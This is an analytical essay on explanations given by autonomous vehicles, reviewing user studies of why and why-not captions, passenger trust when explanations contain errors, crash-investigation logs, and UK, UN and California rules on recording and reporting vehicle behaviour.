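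The results by scene type complicate this account. The type of explanation did not significantly affect scores on near misses, even though the why-not template stressed the rule there. It made the most difference in emergencies, where the why-not group outscored every other group, including the why group, whose template had the same contents. This suggests that the contrastive form has some effect, but the captions were handwritten, and the amount of information in the "justification" slot could vary considerably between them.

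A better experiment would test "why" and "why not" explanations, each with and without a road rule. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the explanation type. The 2022 forest produces explanations without road rules, so if the rule accounts for most of the benefit, switching the forest's output from "why" to "why not" would achieve little.

None of the what-if captions described what would have to change for the car to act differently, so their low score isn't evidence against the tree's what-if explanations.

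People also liked the why explanations best, although they learned more from the why-not ones. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Koo and co-authors. Participants in that study drove more safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings alone could therefore choose the less useful kind.

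### Understanding without trust

Omeiza measured trust before and after the captions, using eight statements about matters such as safety and reliability, and found that it didn't rise. Most of the ratings fell, and fewer people wanted to start using autonomous vehicles. A person's quiz score had almost no correlation with the change in their trust (0.037). By contrast, 27 of 30 participants in a survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025) believed that their trust would improve significantly if an autonomous vehicle could explain its actions.

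This doesn't show that explanations reduce trust, because no group saw the scenes without captions. Some scenes showed the blue car in a collision, and one participant commented that an autonomous car should avoid crashes more often than that. The study can't separate the effect of reading an explanation from the effect of watching a crash. Losing some trust after seeing a crash is also reasonable. A why-not caption may have helped a reader understand that the other driver was at fault, but she may still have wondered why the autonomous car didn't get out of the way.

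### Twenty drivers judge the forest's sentences

The quiz captions came from a person, so the quiz did not show whether a trained model could generate good explanations. To test this, Omeiza and colleagues showed 20 licensed drivers 12 four-second clips from the London recordings, three for each action, with explanations generated from the forest. The drivers rated each explanation from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (correct).

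The averages given earlier correspond to 42 "correct" ratings out of 60 for the why explanations of stops and 7 out of 60 for those of right lane changes. The lowest-rated what-if explanations, those for moves, got 20 out of 60. The drivers could have been divided on all three clips, or all of them could have rated one explanation "correct" and none of them the other two.

They also used two automatic scores to compare a larger set of why explanations with the reference sentences. BLEU measures overlap in words and short phrases. ROUGE-W counts words that appear in the same order in both sentences, with extra weight for unbroken runs. The BLEU column below is the simple average of the low-entropy and high-entropy scores reported earlier.

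| Action | BLEU, average | ROUGE-W, entropy up to 0.95 | ROUGE-W, entropy above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.732 | 0.653 |
| Move | 0.62 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Change lane right | 0.47 | 0.697 | 0.462 |
| Change lane left | 0.53 | 0.627 | 0.672 |

As with BLEU, lower entropy went with a better ROUGE-W score only for stops and right lane changes.

Explanations of right lane changes were the worst by both the automatic scores and the drivers' ratings, but the gap is much smaller in the automatic scores. The average BLEU score for right lane changes is about a fifth lower than for stops, while the number of "correct" ratings is five-sixths lower. The fixed phrasing probably accounts for part of this difference. For example, if the reference is "Vehicle is stopped on ego's lane, so ego moves right" and the program produces "Traffic light is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight",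 seven of the program's eleven words also occur in the reference in the same order, although both the reason and the action are wrong.

The human ratings have a different weakness because they measure the plausibility of an explanation, not its faithfulness. A driver watching a clip can tell whether there is a red light and whether it is a sensible reason to stop, but not what the instructor was thinking or which conditions decided the forest's vote.

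### When the voice in the car is wrong

In *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each took three simulated rides of about four minutes. The forest, with its fallback rules, drafted the explanations, which the researchers edited before a voice spoke them. In one ride, the explanations called every moving vehicle a "vehicle", every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", which was too vague to reveal the perception system's mistakes. The other two rides used specific wording, and the researchers added a few errors to one and many to the other.

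The car drove correctly on all three rides. During each ride, passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and afterwards they rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

| Ride | Wrong explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None noticeable | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
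| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

With specific wording, passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the ride with few, and they pressed the button about three times as often. Their wish to take over did not differ significantly between those two rides, but it was significantly stronger on the ride with many errors than on the ride with vague wording.

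Perceived safety differed by only 0.04 points between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with specific explanations and few errors, and the difference was not statistically significant. The preprint's abstract (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless stated that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when there were few errors. The abstract of the published version claims only that vague explanations didn't make passengers feel safer, which fits the results.

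Passengers' comments better support specific wording. Ten people called the specific explanations with few errors plausible, compared with two for the vague ones, and six found the vague ones unintelligible. But seven people also complained about the timing of the vague explanations, compared with one on each of the other rides, so some of the dislike may have been due to timing rather than vagueness.

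The general word "vehicle" hides a harmless confusion between a van and a car. But calling a red light a "traffic sign" leaves out its colour, which explains the stop and which one passenger asked for. Another passenger felt less anxious with the general words because they were always correct. An explainer could call anything with wheels a "vehicle" and still give the colour of the light, but none of the three rides tested this combination.

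It is also unclear whether designers should want passengers to be calm about these errors. They were harmless because the researchers made sure that they didn't affect the driving. In a real car, software that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the pedestrian's movements badly, and reading a green light as "switched off" may change what the car does. If half of the car's descriptions are wrong, a passenger has good reason to be anxious, and vague wording would reassure her without making the car safer.

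The participants included students and university employees. According to the thesis, several colleagues, including a co-author of the published paper, took part in the lab study. People who know the researchers may be more forgiving of the car than strangers would be, though they would have been equally forgiving on all three rides.

### Errors that passengers can and cannot notice

A larger online experiment supports the main finding. Kaufman and colleagues had 232 people watch videos of simulated drives in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. In one version the explanation was accurate. In another the car described its action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and in the last it described both incorrectly.

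Errors in an explanation made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanation and more eager to take control. They also lowered people's confidence in the car's driving ability, even though the driving hadn't changed. These effects were stronger when the errors were worse or people considered the scene more dangerous. But each person saw the same drive with all three explanations, which made the errors easy to spot, and a passenger who hears only one might miss some. The sample was also young, with a mean age of 23.6.

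Kaufman and colleagues point out that ordinary people can judge driving explanations more easily than, say, medical ones, because most of them know something about driving. This is true of errors that contradict what they can see through the windscreen. In the earlier example, the car stops because of a sign on its stored map, but the surrogate tree's explanation is the visible stop sign. A passenger who looked up and saw the sign would accept that explanation all 500 times, and would wrongly trust the car to stop at a new sign missing from its map. None of these experiments tested an explanation that was right about the road but wrong about the car's reasons, which is the error a surrogate tree is most likely to make.

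A passenger who does notice an error may be unable to act on it. In the simulator, people might want to take over but couldn't. An explanation showing that the car misread a traffic light is more useful to a passenger who can make the car pull over. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) recommends that driverless taxis give timely explanations and solutions in exceptional situations, and an easy way to disengage the vehicle, such as a physical button.

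### What a log can show after a crash

After a crash without witnesses, as in the Molly problem, an investigator wants to know what the car detected, when it detected it and how it responded. A log of observations, rules and actions can provide much of this information if each entry includes the time, speed and distance.

Suppose the car was travelling at 30 mph when its software first recorded a pedestrian crossing 16 metres ahead, and it began to brake 0.3 seconds later. If it slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 13 metres to stop. It covered 4 metres before braking, which left only 12, so it hit her at about 8 mph. If it had braked immediately, it would have stopped in time. An investigator can see from the log that the 0.3-second delay arose in the software that runs between detection and braking.

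If the software first recorded the pedestrian at 8 metres, braking immediately would not have prevented the collision, and the investigator has to find out why it recorded her so late. She may have stepped out from behind a parked van, or she may have been in full view for five seconds while the detector missed her. The log entries would be the same in both cases, so the investigator needs the camera and lidar recordings to tell them apart.

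The Oxford table would not be enough even for the first case, since it has no distances or speeds and records only one road user per lane. An investigator's log needs these details, though a passenger's explanation can omit them. One detailed log could serve both, with a program selecting a short sentence for the passenger. Omeiza and colleagues also suggest that developers could match explanation logs to the driving scenes and use them to improve the perception system.

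The log should store the entries themselves, not just the finished sentences, because the sentences depend on the template used to write them. The quiz's template for why-not explanations of collisions requires a reason the car was in the right. That suited the quiz, because another road user had broken a rule in the collision scenes. If a manufacturer used the same template in real cars, every crash would be explained as if the car had been in the right, even when the car had caused it. With the entries, an investigator can generate her own explanation and check the manufacturer's.

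An investigator also needs to know where each entry in the car's log came from. When a surrogate tree supplies the reason for an action, the log should label that reason as a reconstruction, because the driving software may have acted on something else. Likewise, a road rule in the log, such as "drivers must wait at a red light", is evidence about the car's decision only if the planner tested that rule before the car acted.

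### Duties to record and to answer

In 2022, Omeiza found the rules on explanation too abstract to guide a designer. He quotes the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation, in a UK Law Commission consultation paper, that automated decisions should be explainable and that vehicles should keep their most important data from before, during and after a crash. He objects that the recommendation doesn't specify how much detail each audience should get or what each part of the driving software has to explain.

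One legal argument for intelligible explanations relies on Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to give people information about their personal data in an intelligible form. A record of where a passenger travelled is personal data, but the reason the car braked at a junction may well not be, so the article is a weak basis for a general duty to explain driving.

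Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. It leaves later regulations to set much of the detail about what companies must record and share.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to record events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre, along with when each happened. An investigator can use this record to establish whether the system or the driver was in control. The record doesn't include the system's observations or the rules it applied, so the investigator can't use it to find out whether the system had detected a pedestrian.

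Under a California Department of Motor Vehicles rule that took effect on 1 July 2026, a police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle may issue a notice to its manufacturer (*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). A department spokesman quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* said the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior."

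The California Legislature's AB 1777 requires each notice to state at least the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the vehicle's licence plate. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, unless the DMV sets a different period. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that manufacturers must also give the DMV details of any incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it is marked for priority review. The DMV investigates and decides what the manufacturer has to fix. If the manufacturer can't fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

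The bill only requires a notice to include what an officer can observe from the roadside, which doesn't include the reason for the car's action, so the manufacturer has to find that in its own records. Suppose a notice alleges that a car passed a school bus while its stop arm was out. The log for that minute might show that the software hadn't detected the stop arm, that it had detected the arm but prioritized moving out of the bus's way, or that a remote assistant had reported the signals as off. Without a log, the manufacturer would have to guess the reason within 72 hours.
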